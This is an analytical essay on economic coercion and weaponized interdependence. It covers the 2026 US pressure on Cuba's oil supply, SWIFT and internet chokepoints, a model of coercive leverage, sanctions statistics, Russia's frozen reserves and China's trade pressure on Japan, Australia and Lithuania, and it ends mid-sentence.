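# Weaponized interdependence and the weakness of norms against economic coercion

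## What counts as economic coercion, and what would a norm against it forbid?

A state engages in economic coercion when it threatens or inflicts economic losses to make another state change a policy. Governments do this by imposing tariffs, banning exports, or shutting foreign banks and firms out of their markets. The states best placed to do it control something that others need and cannot quickly get elsewhere.

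Cuba's loss of imported oil in 2026 is a recent case. The island produces only about 40% of the 100,000 barrels it needs each day. Venezuela sent 61% of its imported oil in 2025 and Mexico 25%, according to *Impact of the oil blockade on humanitarian needs* (2026), by the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS. Venezuelan shipments ended on 3 January, when the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Mexico suspended its own by the end of the month. On 29 January President Trump signed an order, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (Federal Register, 2026), threatening extra tariffs on goods from any country that supplied Cuba with oil, directly or through intermediaries. Cuba had almost no foreign currency to attract other sellers. By April its daily power cuts lasted 12 to 20 hours. One Russian tanker brought enough oil for nine or ten days,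 according to Think Global Health's *Cuba's Health Care Buckles Under Fuel Blockade*. On 13 May the energy minister announced that the reserves of diesel and fuel oil had run out.

The United States used access to its own market to pressure other countries that were selling Cuba this oil. On 1 May a further order replaced the tariff threat with sanctions that reached foreign banks. Penalties on third-country firms that deal with a target are called secondary sanctions. In November the US government listed five Cuban-flagged vessels as blocked property and opened the way to penalties on more foreign companies, as Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Targets Cuba's Oil Tanker Fleet in New Sanctions Crackdown*. The case is not purely one of economic coercion, because it began with an armed operation in Venezuela, and by October the United States had intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel bound for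 the island, as CBS News reported in *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba as energy blockade tightens*. Cuba's power grid had also been collapsing since 2024, and ACAPS did not attribute Mexico's decision to any single cause. The January order therefore cannot be blamed for every blackout, though it made the shortage much harder to escape.

### Coercion and its neighbours

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a state imposes for political ends. Export controls are legal requirements to get government permission before sending goods, software or technology abroad. A government may use either instrument for several purposes. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines geoeconomics as the use of a country's economic strength to influence foreigners for geopolitical or economic goals. Coercion is the part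 of geoeconomics that works by conditional threat.

Economic coercion is conditional. A state tells its target, in effect, that a loss will stop, or never come, if the target does as it asks. If the threat works, the state need not carry it out. In denial, the loss is itself the aim, and a state withholds a good to keep a rival weaker, whatever the rival does. A state punishes a target for something it has already done and asks for nothing further. Trade protection shelters domestic producers, and foreign losses are a by-product. A useful test for coercion is therefore to ask what the target could do to end the measure.

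Ordinary bargaining is harder to separate from coercion, since each side in a bargain implicitly threatens to walk away. Coercion usually involves a threat to make the other side worse off than it already is, rather than a refusal to grant something new. It also usually uses trade to extract something unrelated to trade, rather than better terms for the exchange itself. Neither distinction is decisive. A country that has sold into a market for thirty years, for example, will treat the closing of that market as an injury, even if nobody ever promised to keep it open.

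The tariff threat over Greenland was clearly coercive. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries that opposed American control of the island. The tariff would start in February and rise to 25% on 1 June unless a deal was reached for "the Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says 8 EU countries to be charged 10% tariff* (2026). Protectionism does not explain the tariff, because it would end once Denmark sold the territory and so would give American manufacturers no lasting shelter. The demand was also unrelated to trade, and the threat put at risk Washington's recent trade deals with the European Union and the United Kingdom, as Axios noted in *Trump announces tariffs on 8 NATO allies in latest push to acquire Greenland* (2026).

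A chip ban meant only to slow a rival is denial rather than coercion. In October 2022 Washington began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Washington named no concession that China could make to have the rule lifted, so the rule counts as denial however much it harms China. If a government later offers to relax such a ban in return for something, the ban becomes coercive.

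The freeze on Russia's reserves serves several purposes. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze roughly $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. This punished the invasion and also kept money from a government at war, which is denial. The freeze became coercive as well in 2023, when the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, said the assets would stay frozen until Russia paid for the damage it had done. Many people who would call the freeze coercive would also call it right. Those judgements need to be kept separate, because coercion is a matter of how a measure is structured, while its justification depends largely on what provoked it.

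The last example is the United States' refusal on 1 July 2026 to extend its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, the USMCA, for another 16 years. The pact remains in force for ten years with annual reviews. *US declines to extend North American trade deal* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the United States wants smaller trade deficits and the return of manufacturing jobs. The refusal is mostly ordinary bargaining, with some protection in it, because the parties had agreed to the review in advance, the demands concern trade, and nobody loses existing access at once. It does put pressure on the weaker partners, because it creates uncertainty for firms whose supply chains cross all three countries (Hürriyet Daily News, *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form*). American officials also wanted terms that keep other countries from benefiting from the pact. That demand is closer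 to coercion because it can affect Mexico's dealings with third states.

Governments rarely have a single purpose and do not always admit their main one. The best evidence of it is often the terms on which they promise to stop. Under the January order on Cuba, the president may modify the measures if Cuba, or another country the order affects, "align[s] sufficiently with the United States on national security and foreign policy matters". Mexico and other suppliers faced a specific demand to send Cuba no oil, but the demand on Cuba was so vague that only the president could say when Cuba had met it. A target that cannot tell what would satisfy the sender is in much the same position as a target of denial.

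Careless use of terms makes economic coercion harder to define. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Daniel Drezner complains that, judging by public commentary, "anything and everything has been weaponized", and that analysts use the word to attract attention and inflate threats. "Coercion" can be overused in the same way, and if it covers every unwelcome trade policy, a norm against it would forbid much ordinary trade policy.

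### Where the power comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade confers power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any sovereign state can stop its own exports and imports, but whether this gives it power over a partner depends on which of them can better bear the interruption. Hirschman was thinking of Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only one or two per cent of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

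Hirschman called this the influence effect. He distinguished it from the supply effect, in which imports make a country richer and better armed. A country becomes dependent through its gains from trade, so a powerful state can win influence over a small partner by offering it unusually good terms. The state's leverage depends on how much the partner would still lose from a cutoff after finding the best substitutes it can. A large trade in wheat that many countries sell may therefore give less leverage than a small trade in a part that only one firm makes.

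A target may refuse to give way even if it would lose more than the sender. It has reason to yield only if the threatened loss is worse than the concession, and reason to believe the threat only if the sender's own loss would be small compared with the value of what it demands. Denmark would suffer more than the United States from a tariff between them, but it might still prefer the tariff to selling Greenland.

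The economist Barry Eichengreen notes that Hirschman's book "sank like a stone" on publication but has come back into fashion along with geoeconomics. Hirschman dealt mainly with pairs of countries. Newer work, above all Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence, deals with whole networks and how a state that controls a central point in finance or technology can use it to watch, pressure or exclude everyone who depends on it. A country can often leave a lopsided partnership by finding another partner, as Drezner points out, but a network that everybody uses is harder to leave.

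The other standard work, David Baldwin's *Economic Statecraft* (1985), treats such pressure as a normal part of foreign policy. It defines economic statecraft by the means used, as attempts to influence other states with resources that have a market price, which include aid and trade preferences as well as embargoes. Baldwin disputes the common opinion that economic tools do not work, and argues that a tool should be judged against the alternatives open to the government at the time, such as war, a diplomatic note, or doing nothing. A norm that took economic pressure away from governments would leave them their other instruments, some of which kill more people. Baldwin's approach does not show that economic pressure is harmless, however, and in the Cuban case much of the loss fell on hospitals.

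### What a norm would have to specify

A norm is a shared standard of what states ought and ought not to do. A government that breaks a norm meets reproach and generally feels that it owes an excuse, which distinguishes a norm from a habit. A taboo is a norm so strong that officials hardly consider breaking it, even when doing so would be advantageous; the usual example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. A bright line is a boundary so clear that everyone can tell when somebody has crossed it. Norms and bright lines can exist without each other. There is a norm against torture even though governments argue over which methods amount to torture, while a customs frontier is a clear boundary that no norm forbids people to cross.

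Economic pressure has no obvious bright line like the one between using a nuclear weapon and not using one. A tariff can rise by degrees from 10% to 25%, and licensing delays can lengthen until they amount to an embargo. Anyone defining a norm against economic coercion would have to settle at least which acts count, who can commit them, who can be a victim, how severe the pressure must be, and what exceptions apply.

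A norm against economic coercion has to specify which acts it forbids. If it forbids only conditional threats, it would cover the Greenland tariff but not the chip ban, and it would give states a reason to keep their demands vague. If it also forbids refusing to sell, states would have something close to a duty to supply their rivals, even with weapons, which hardly any government would accept.

The coercing actor can be hard to identify because states mostly act through firms and other states. Think Global Health describes American and European suppliers cancelling service and spare-parts contracts for Cuban medical equipment because they feared secondary sanctions, without an official having to order each cancellation. Mexico's president called the halt in oil shipments to Cuba a sovereign decision. A norm that binds only the state making the threat leaves these intermediaries free to comply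 with the threat, but extending the norm to them would require them to bear penalties over a dispute between others.

A norm might protect governments' freedom to choose policies, or it might protect the people who live under them. ACAPS estimates that the fuel shortage in Cuba affected nine million people, and under a rule to protect civilians, that harm would matter whatever Washington was demanding. The same rule would have little bearing on a freeze on central bank reserves, unless the freeze left a country unable to pay for food.

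Any threshold of harm would be hard to apply because senders do not know beforehand how much harm they will do. Drezner recalls that measures by the first Trump administration nearly bankrupted Rusal, a Russian aluminium company, and ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which the administration had neither foreseen nor intended. The size of the trade is also a poor guide to harm, because an embargo that does little damage to one country can stop another country's water pumps.

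Exceptions may be the hardest part of such a norm to define. Most governments that dislike economic pressure would still want to use it against an invader. But nearly every government that applies it can cite some wrong by the target. The order on Cuba cites a Russian listening post, support for terrorist groups and the persecution of political opponents. If each government could decide for itself when an exception for security or human rights applied, the exception would excuse almost all the coercion that states now practise. Without any exceptions, a country whose neighbour had been invaded could respond only by protesting or by military means.

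A narrow rule could avoid most of these difficulties. It might forbid states from cutting off civilians' food, medicine and fuel in order to gain territory or replace a government. Outsiders could police such a rule fairly easily, but it would not affect most economic coercion or any of the competition over chips. A broader rule would cover more coercion but give governments more to argue about in every case.

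States that control central points in finance, supply chains and technology often use them against others. Why has no taboo formed against this, and what restrains those states instead? Will the same restraints be enough when a state's lead in artificial intelligence gives it control over chips, computing power and access to models?

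## How does control of a network become power over other states?

The two American orders against Cuba's suppliers relied on different kinds of power. The tariff threat in January drew on the size of the American market. The sanctions in May reached foreign banks, and a bank that loses its American business usually also loses the ability to make dollar payments for its customers elsewhere. An exporter shut out of the United States may find buyers in Asia, but a bank that cannot handle dollars will struggle to serve even its Asian customers. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman built their theory of weaponized interdependence around threats like the one in May.

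Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that important networks in finance and communications have become more centralized. They were responding to a more hopeful view of globalization. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work helped shape the study of interdependence, expected the world's networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided with time. Anne-Marie Slaughter pictured a web in which many paths join any two points, so that power comes from working with others. In such a web, a state that closed one path would mostly inconvenience itself.

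### How hubs form

Network researchers call the members of a network nodes and the connections between them ties. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. In the simplest models of how hubs arise, each new node is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. As thousands of nodes join, a small early lead grows and the network becomes very unequal.

Newcomers have good reasons to behave this way. A payment system is worth more to a bank if most other banks already use it. Operators save money by routing traffic through a centre, and well-connected members pick up information that makes others want to connect to them. A better service is not enough to displace an existing hub, because users have to move together. Someone who dislikes Facebook, for example, gains little by leaving if their friends stay.

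Businesses built these hubs for profit and convenience, mostly without a strategic plan from Washington. In *Underground Empire* (2023), which grew out of the article, Farrell and Newman describe the result as a "system of tunnels and conduits" that the United States could move into. Engelsberg Ideas' review, *How America became the world's Leviathan*, highlights the phrase. Drezner adds that inattention may have helped, because banks and weaker states joined freely while nobody was using the networks against them. A cooperative of private banks also looked less threatening than a foreign government. Customers were warier of pipelines and railways, where the state was visibly involved from the start.

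The central companies, cables and data centres also clustered in rich countries, above all the United States, because American and other Western firms led in the relevant technologies during the latest wave of globalization. The European Union and, increasingly, China control some of these hubs as well. Most other states control none, though they may still be able to disrupt a network.

The theory does not cover every market. Many countries sell oil, and Farrell and Newman note that the oil trade has no single point of control. Cuba's fuel shortage is consistent with this, since Washington had to deter the sellers one by one.

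### From a hub to a lever

A government gains little from hosting a hub unless it can compel the people who run it. To do that, the government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies to use that authority. The United States has the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions, and it acquired further legal powers over finance after September 2001. SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, has been on the European Union's territory from the beginning. But the EU had no comparable agency, and its members had to agree unanimously on sanctions. When several governments share authority over a hub, each may need the others' consent to use that authority. Domestic law can also limit how a government uses a hub. European privacy rules, for example, restrict the data that internet companies may collect and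 keep.

A government that meets these conditions can use a hub to watch others or to exclude them. Farrell and Newman call the power to watch the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. A state can learn about dealings between foreigners who have no connection with it by reading what passes through a hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to the network or to penalize them for using it. Surveillance can go on in secret for years and leaves the network intact, while exclusion is hard to hide and gives every other user a reason to think about alternatives.

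Britain had both powers before the First World War. London was the centre of world trade finance and insurance, which gave British planners unusual insight into where strategic goods were going and how to stop them. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on, and it planned extensively to use this against its enemies' economies. Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless.

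### SWIFT

Until the 1970s, banks sent international payment instructions over slow, insecure public telegram and telex lines. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a private system and hoped that other banks would adopt it. Its competitors did not want to depend on it, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put the headquarters near Brussels to keep out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT carries the messages by which one bank tells another to pay and verifies who sent them, but it does not hold or move money.

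About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. European regulators unintentionally made it more central. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, which ran a banking business, the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions then joined, and SWIFT became even harder to do without.

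Governments wanted SWIFT's records well before they could get them. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks concerned. Subpoenas from American investigators also failed. In an interview with Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell recalls that SWIFT could call on friends in the US Treasury, which then thought it part of its job to protect the financial system from America's own security agencies.

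The Treasury reversed its position after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its lawyers concluded that they could enforce subpoenas against SWIFT, which kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury then used the data to trace terrorist financing, under a programme that stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds. Washington sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner to defend the programme, and European governments came to accept it as long as they received some of the intelligence.

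This before-and-after comparison is some of the best evidence for the theory. SWIFT was already dominant in the 1990s, but the United States could not yet read its traffic. The main changes in 2001 were the law that officials were willing to invoke and the attitude of the agency that invoked it.

Iranian banks were cut off from SWIFT a decade later. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 Iranian institutions relied on the network. An American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT in a January 2012 letter of helping to finance a nuclear weapons programme. Within days a Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the European Union, worried about Iran's nuclear programme and under American pressure, banned messaging services from dealing with the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected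 them, and its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

The disconnection shut Iran's central bank and other major banks out of the main channel for international payments. It coincided with an oil embargo and other financial sanctions, so nobody can say how much it achieved alone. Iran evidently took it seriously. Farrell and Newman report that its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement lifted it.

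The United States and the European Union had acted together in 2012, and Farrell and Newman thought neither could easily have done so alone. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and again threatened SWIFT with sanctions, this time against European wishes. SWIFT cut off key Iranian institutions, saying it was acting to keep the financial system stable. SWIFT's headquarters in Belgium therefore gave the European Union less control than one might expect from the theory. SWIFT's member banks could hardly risk a quarrel with the United States, and Europe had no way to compensate them for one.

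Joanna Caytas, writing in a law journal, called disconnection from SWIFT "the financial market equivalent of crossing the nuclear threshold". She was describing how much damage disconnection does and how few substitutes exist. The comparison fails as a guide to what governments feel free to do, since they imposed disconnection in 2012 and a single government forced another six years later.

### The internet: watching without excluding

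The internet is open to this sort of control because much of its traffic and data is concentrated in relatively few cables, exchange points and companies. Its engineers had designed it to route data around any blockage, and many people, including President Bill Clinton, thought governments could not control it. But roughly 300 undersea cables came to carry 97% of the traffic between continents. When a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt in 2008, much of the Middle East and South Asia went offline. Within Europe and the United States, most traffic passes through exchange points in major cities, and a few American companies store a large part of the world's data. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70% of global web traffic passed through Northern Virginia.

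Under a programme called PRISM, American intelligence agencies could compel technology companies to hand over the records of foreigners. They also copied data in bulk where cables came ashore and from the networks of telecoms companies such as AT&T, and tapped traffic between Google's data centres without the company's knowledge. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. European governments also spied, but they had fewer hubs at home, so they relied heavily on what Washington chose to share.

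Yet the same government rarely tried to shut anybody out of the internet. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to a lack of suitable institutions. Since the 1990s Washington had let internet companies regulate themselves, and a 1996 law protected them from liability for what their users posted. No agency could order a platform to drop another country's citizens the way the Treasury could order a bank to drop a customer. The government even wrote exceptions into its Iran sanctions so that technology companies could keep supporting open communication there. In 2009 an American official asked Twitter to postpone a maintenance shutdown during protests in Iran. The request was controversial, and no official publicly made another like it.

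But Farrell and Newman also give a strategic reason. Three administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies abroad, and they could hardly ask other states not to control it while doing so themselves. This makes the case weaker evidence for the importance of institutions than SWIFT, because a government that does not want to exclude anyone has no reason to create an agency to do it. The American campaign against WikiLeaks, a website that published secret government documents, also fits the institutional explanation poorly. Natasha Tusikov examines the campaign in a chapter of the 2021 volume *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021) summarizes her chapter as showing that payment companies stopped serving the site under American pressure, that it lost its domain name, and that Amazon disabled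 its cloud storage. Informal pressure on firms was enough to shut out one small organization, but cutting off a whole country would probably have taken formal powers.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

Farrell and Newman explain where this power comes from but do not measure it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a way to do so. When a dominant state, or hegemon, makes a demand of a foreign firm, the firm can comply, bear the cost and keep its access to everything the hegemon controls, or it can refuse and make do with other suppliers. If the firm earns V with full access and V₀ after exclusion, and the demand costs it T, it complies as long as V − T is at least V₀. The most the hegemon can extract is therefore V − V₀.

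How large that gap is depends on the substitutes, as Hirschman saw. A standard formula in trade economics shows how quickly the gap can widen. Suppose that a buyer spreads its spending on some input over several suppliers and then loses those that received a share s of it. The cost of getting the same useful amount of the input rises by the multiple

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)).

Here e is the elasticity of substitution, which must be greater than 1 and is higher when the buyer can more easily replace one supplier's product with another's. The formula follows from the price index economists usually use for a varied basket. Raising that index to the power 1 − e gives a total in which each supplier's share equals its share of spending. Removing the lost suppliers leaves 1 − s of the total, and converting back to a price gives the multiple above.

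The figures in this table are illustrative and calculated from the formula for two values of e. They do not describe any particular market.

| Share of spending lost (s) | Cost multiple if hard to replace (e = 2) | Cost multiple if easy to replace (e = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |

When replacement is hard, raising a supplier's market share from 80% to 90% doubles the buyer's cost, as does raising it from zero to 50%. When replacement is easy, a supplier with 90% of the market can raise the cost by only a little over half. A high market share is therefore weak evidence of power unless we also know how well the remaining suppliers can replace the lost supply.

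Clayton and colleagues set e at 6 for goods and at 1.78 for financial services, though they admit that estimates for finance are noisy. At 1.78, losing suppliers with 80% of the market would multiply the cost about eight times, and losing 90% about nineteen times. These multiples apply only to the part of an input that a country buys abroad, and most countries can also turn to producers at home. For goods with an e of 6, losing 90% of the foreign supply would raise the cost of the foreign part by nearly 60%. If a country buys half of these goods at home and can switch between home and foreign goods half as easily as between foreign suppliers, the total cost would rise by about 20%. Finance is also a small item in most firms' budgets, so even a huge increase in its cost would raise the total cost of doing business by much less.

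The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers do not raise their prices and that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. The first weeks of a cutoff can be much worse than the formula suggests, because a factory that could find another supplier within a year may have to close within a month.

Clayton and colleagues apply the full version of their measure to 2019 data and find that finance is an important source of American power over other countries, while nearly all of China's power comes from manufactured goods. The United States is much stronger when combined with its allies, because together with the euro area, Britain, Japan and other partners it often provides more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country buys abroad, and the curve is steepest at such high shares. These estimates may understate China's power over particular goods, because they group all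 goods together and so hide its position in some minerals.

By the same arithmetic, even a small alternative supplier can protect a target. If Chinese banks supplied a tenth of the world's financial services, the American-led group would still look dominant, but a small or medium-sized country could use those banks to withstand much of the group's pressure. China would not gain the power that the group lost, because customers could replace Chinese suppliers too. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could make themselves much safer by diversifying their sources of a few critical inputs, without giving up most of their trade.

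When both sides in the model anticipate coercion, the hegemon tries to increase what others would lose by refusing its demands. It encourages them to use its services and discourages them from developing their own, even beyond the point at which further integration makes the world richer. Other governments subsidize home alternatives and restrict the hegemon's services so that their firms would lose less by refusing. In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the entire gain from integration, so every other country does best to keep its services out completely. They all end up poorer than they would have been without coercion. The hegemon does better if it can commit in advance to taking only part of the gain, because other countries then keep using its services.

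That result gives a powerful state a selfish reason to accept rules, but only if other countries believe its promise to follow them. The model also understates the losses that coercion often brings the hegemon. A hegemon loses nothing by shutting out one small foreign bank, but its own firms lose business when it shuts out a large economy. And V − V₀ is a limit on what firms will put up with, while governments sometimes refuse demands even when they would lose less by accepting.

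### Disputes over the theory

Several contributors to the 2021 volume, which Farrell and Newman edited with Drezner, accept that hubs confer power but question how much that power explains. Thomas Oatley, a specialist in international finance, extends the account of American financial sanctions and considers why their record is uneven. Stuster reports that the sanctions worked first against terrorist organizations and then helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, but have been less effective against stronger states such as Russia. Bruce Jentleson similarly objects that the theory measures a state's power and gives too little weight to whether others do what that state wants.

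Michael Mastanduno's chapter, "Hegemony and Fear", argues that a state's decision to exploit its position in a network depends largely on how threatened its leaders feel. Drezner credits him with observing that the opportunity to exploit a hub and the willingness to do so do not always coincide. The history of SWIFT supports this, since the opportunity existed for years before an attack on American soil created the will. A theory of network structure can therefore identify which states are able to coerce others without predicting when they will start.

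Drezner thinks controlling a hub affects how often states try coercion more than how often they succeed. A state that dominates a network needs fewer partners and has less reason to worry that a rival will rescue the target. It also loses less from each attempt, which makes both allies and enemies tempting targets.

Farrell and Newman never thought the arrangement would last on its own. "This was not an equilibrium," Farrell told Krugman in September 2026, at least unless the dominant power was extremely careful. The more it used its chokepoints, the more others would defend themselves or retaliate. The 2019 article already gave examples. After Washington barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American components in 2018, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips. When Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT over its first attack on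 Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Each such response can provoke others, a pattern scholars call an economic security dilemma.

America's allies could do more damage than its enemies by leaving American networks, because European countries already control some hubs and could most plausibly set up others. Their first attempt, a separate channel for payments to Iran created after 2018, did not stop many European companies from pulling out of the country. The historian Harold James expects overuse of chokepoints to undo dominant powers, as overextension once did. Stuster is less sure that use is the deciding factor, since a rising China would probably build its own networks even if Washington never used a chokepoint.

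In 2021 both Stuster and Drezner found that the American position was largely intact and that attempts to replace the dollar were weak. But if Clayton and colleagues are right about how leverage changes with market share, an alternative with a tenth of the market could remove much of Washington's leverage while the dollar still looked secure.

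## How often do states use economic coercion, and does it work?

The danger of overusing chokepoints has not led governments to use sanctions more sparingly. The Global Sanctions Data Base, compiled by a team of economists, lists 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous release, which listed 1,547 cases up to 2023. The release that ended in 2016 listed 729. Some of this growth probably comes from older cases that the compilers found later. The number of sanctions in force at one time is a better guide. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this number rose from about 200 to about 600 in the ten years to 2023.

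A case in the database is a political decision by a country, a group of countries or an international organization to restrict economic dealings with another country. The restriction may apply to trade, finance, travel, arms or military ties. A travel ban on a few generals and an oil embargo can therefore each count as one case. Financial measures appear in 1,072 of the 1,794 cases. Complete trade embargoes covered 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003.

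The total covers only measures that a government imposed, so it misses threats that were never carried out. It also excludes unofficial boycotts, which China has often used, and retaliation that the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) permit. But it includes some sanctions that are not coercive, because they only punish a target or deny it weapons.

The United States accounts for almost half of all cases in most years, and in 2023 it had sanctions in force against 113 countries. Russia had sanctions on 53 countries, Britain on 50 and China on 47. Democracies impose sanctions more often than autocracies do and are sanctioned much less often. In the early 2020s, about 27% of world trade in goods was between countries with some sanction in place between them, but sanctions directly affect a much smaller share, as Iacoviello (2025) points out in *International Economic Sanctions*.

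### Russia's frozen reserves

Western governments carried out the 2022 freeze by forbidding their banks and depositories to handle transactions for Russia's central bank. The demand that Russia pay for the war damage came a year later. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) reports that about €210 billion of the roughly €260 billion frozen is in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and other investors.

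Russia lost the use of nearly half its reserves overnight. The rouble plunged, and the central bank more than doubled its main interest rate to 20% and restricted transfers abroad. The rouble recovered within about two months. Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that Russia needed neither its reserves nor new Western loans to keep fighting, as long as somebody bought its oil. China and India did, and their share of Russia's crude exports rose from about a quarter in 2021 to close to three quarters in early 2023. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that cheaper trade with China, India and Turkey may have fully offset what Russia lost in trade with the countries imposing sanctions.

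The freeze on Russia's reserves has also hurt the states that imposed it. Russia blocked Western investors' money in return, and its central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court. Central banks around the world bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their earlier pace, partly because gold in a country's own vault is one of the few reserves that no foreign government can freeze. Inflation and other worries also contributed to the buying.

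Western governments have argued ever since over whether to spend the frozen Russian assets. In 2024 the EU began sending Ukraine the profits that Euroclear earned on them, and the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion against future profits. Euroclear reported in October 2026 that its income from the assets was €3.6 billion, 6% less than a year earlier (Москва 24, *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов*, 2026).

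Spending the frozen assets themselves is harder. In 2025 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine the cash that had built up at Euroclear, to be repaid only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected that it might have to cover the cost if a court or a peace agreement required the money's return. That December, EU leaders chose instead to borrow €90 billion jointly for Ukraine. They also made the freeze indefinite, so that a single member state could no longer end it by blocking the renewal required every six months.

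The dispute was still ongoing in November 2026. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that handing over the assets could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). About €185 billion was at stake, more than 80% of Euroclear's balance sheet.

The freeze has so far failed as coercion, because Russia has neither stopped the war nor paid for the damage. It has done better at denying Russia the use of the assets, and it has produced some income for Ukraine. Its coercive value now depends on the promise to return the assets. If the EU spent them, it would help Ukraine but lose the one thing it could offer Russia in exchange for a settlement.

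### China against Japan, Australia and Lithuania

China has often applied economic pressure without announcing it. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and Beijing demanded his release. About two weeks later traders reported that Chinese ports had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. These metals are used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China then mined more than 90% of the world's supply. Japan freed the captain within days of the reports, but the traders said shipments did not return to normal until November.

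China denied that there was an embargo, and Japanese port records do not show a uniform drop in arrivals. Beijing had already cut its export quotas for all buyers that summer. During the dispute, it detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. Any restriction on rare earth exports to Japan may therefore have had little to do with the captain's release.

Because of the episode, Japanese manufacturers faced a period of scarcity and very high prices, and China lost customers. Japan paid for research into substitutes and helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and over the following decade it reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Japan, the United States and the EU also won a WTO case against China's quotas. But a 60% share still left Japan exposed. In January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan, China banned exports of goods with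 both civilian and military uses to Japan's military.

Australia's dispute with China began in April 2020, when the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. Over the next year China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on wine, and blocked coal, timber, lobsters and other goods with little or no formal explanation. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included Australia's ban on the telecoms company Huawei and its laws against foreign interference.

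Most of the exporters found other buyers. In the year to mid-2021, sales to China of the goods it had targeted fell by about A$5.4 billion, according to Australia's treasurer, while sales of the same goods elsewhere rose by A$4.4 billion. Barley and coal are standard products that many countries buy. Winemakers did much worse, because no other country could replace the market they had built in China for expensive red wine. China did not target iron ore, since its steel mills got most of their imported ore from Australia. It also had to replace Australian coal during a power shortage in 2021.

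Australia did not give way on any of China's main grievances, and in September 2021 it announced a plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. A new government took office in Canberra in 2022 and spoke more mildly, perhaps because of the restrictions. China then lifted them one by one, ending with lobsters in late 2024.

Lithuania sent only about 1% of its exports to China, so Beijing could not do much harm by stopping them. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" rather than the usual "Taipei", which Beijing treated as a step towards recognizing Taiwan as a state. China downgraded diplomatic relations and wanted the decision reversed. Lithuanian exporters found that their country had disappeared from the Chinese customs system, and Chinese officials reportedly pressed foreign manufacturers to stop using Lithuanian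 parts. The pressure on manufacturers threatened Lithuania's trade with Germany, which was much larger than its trade with China.

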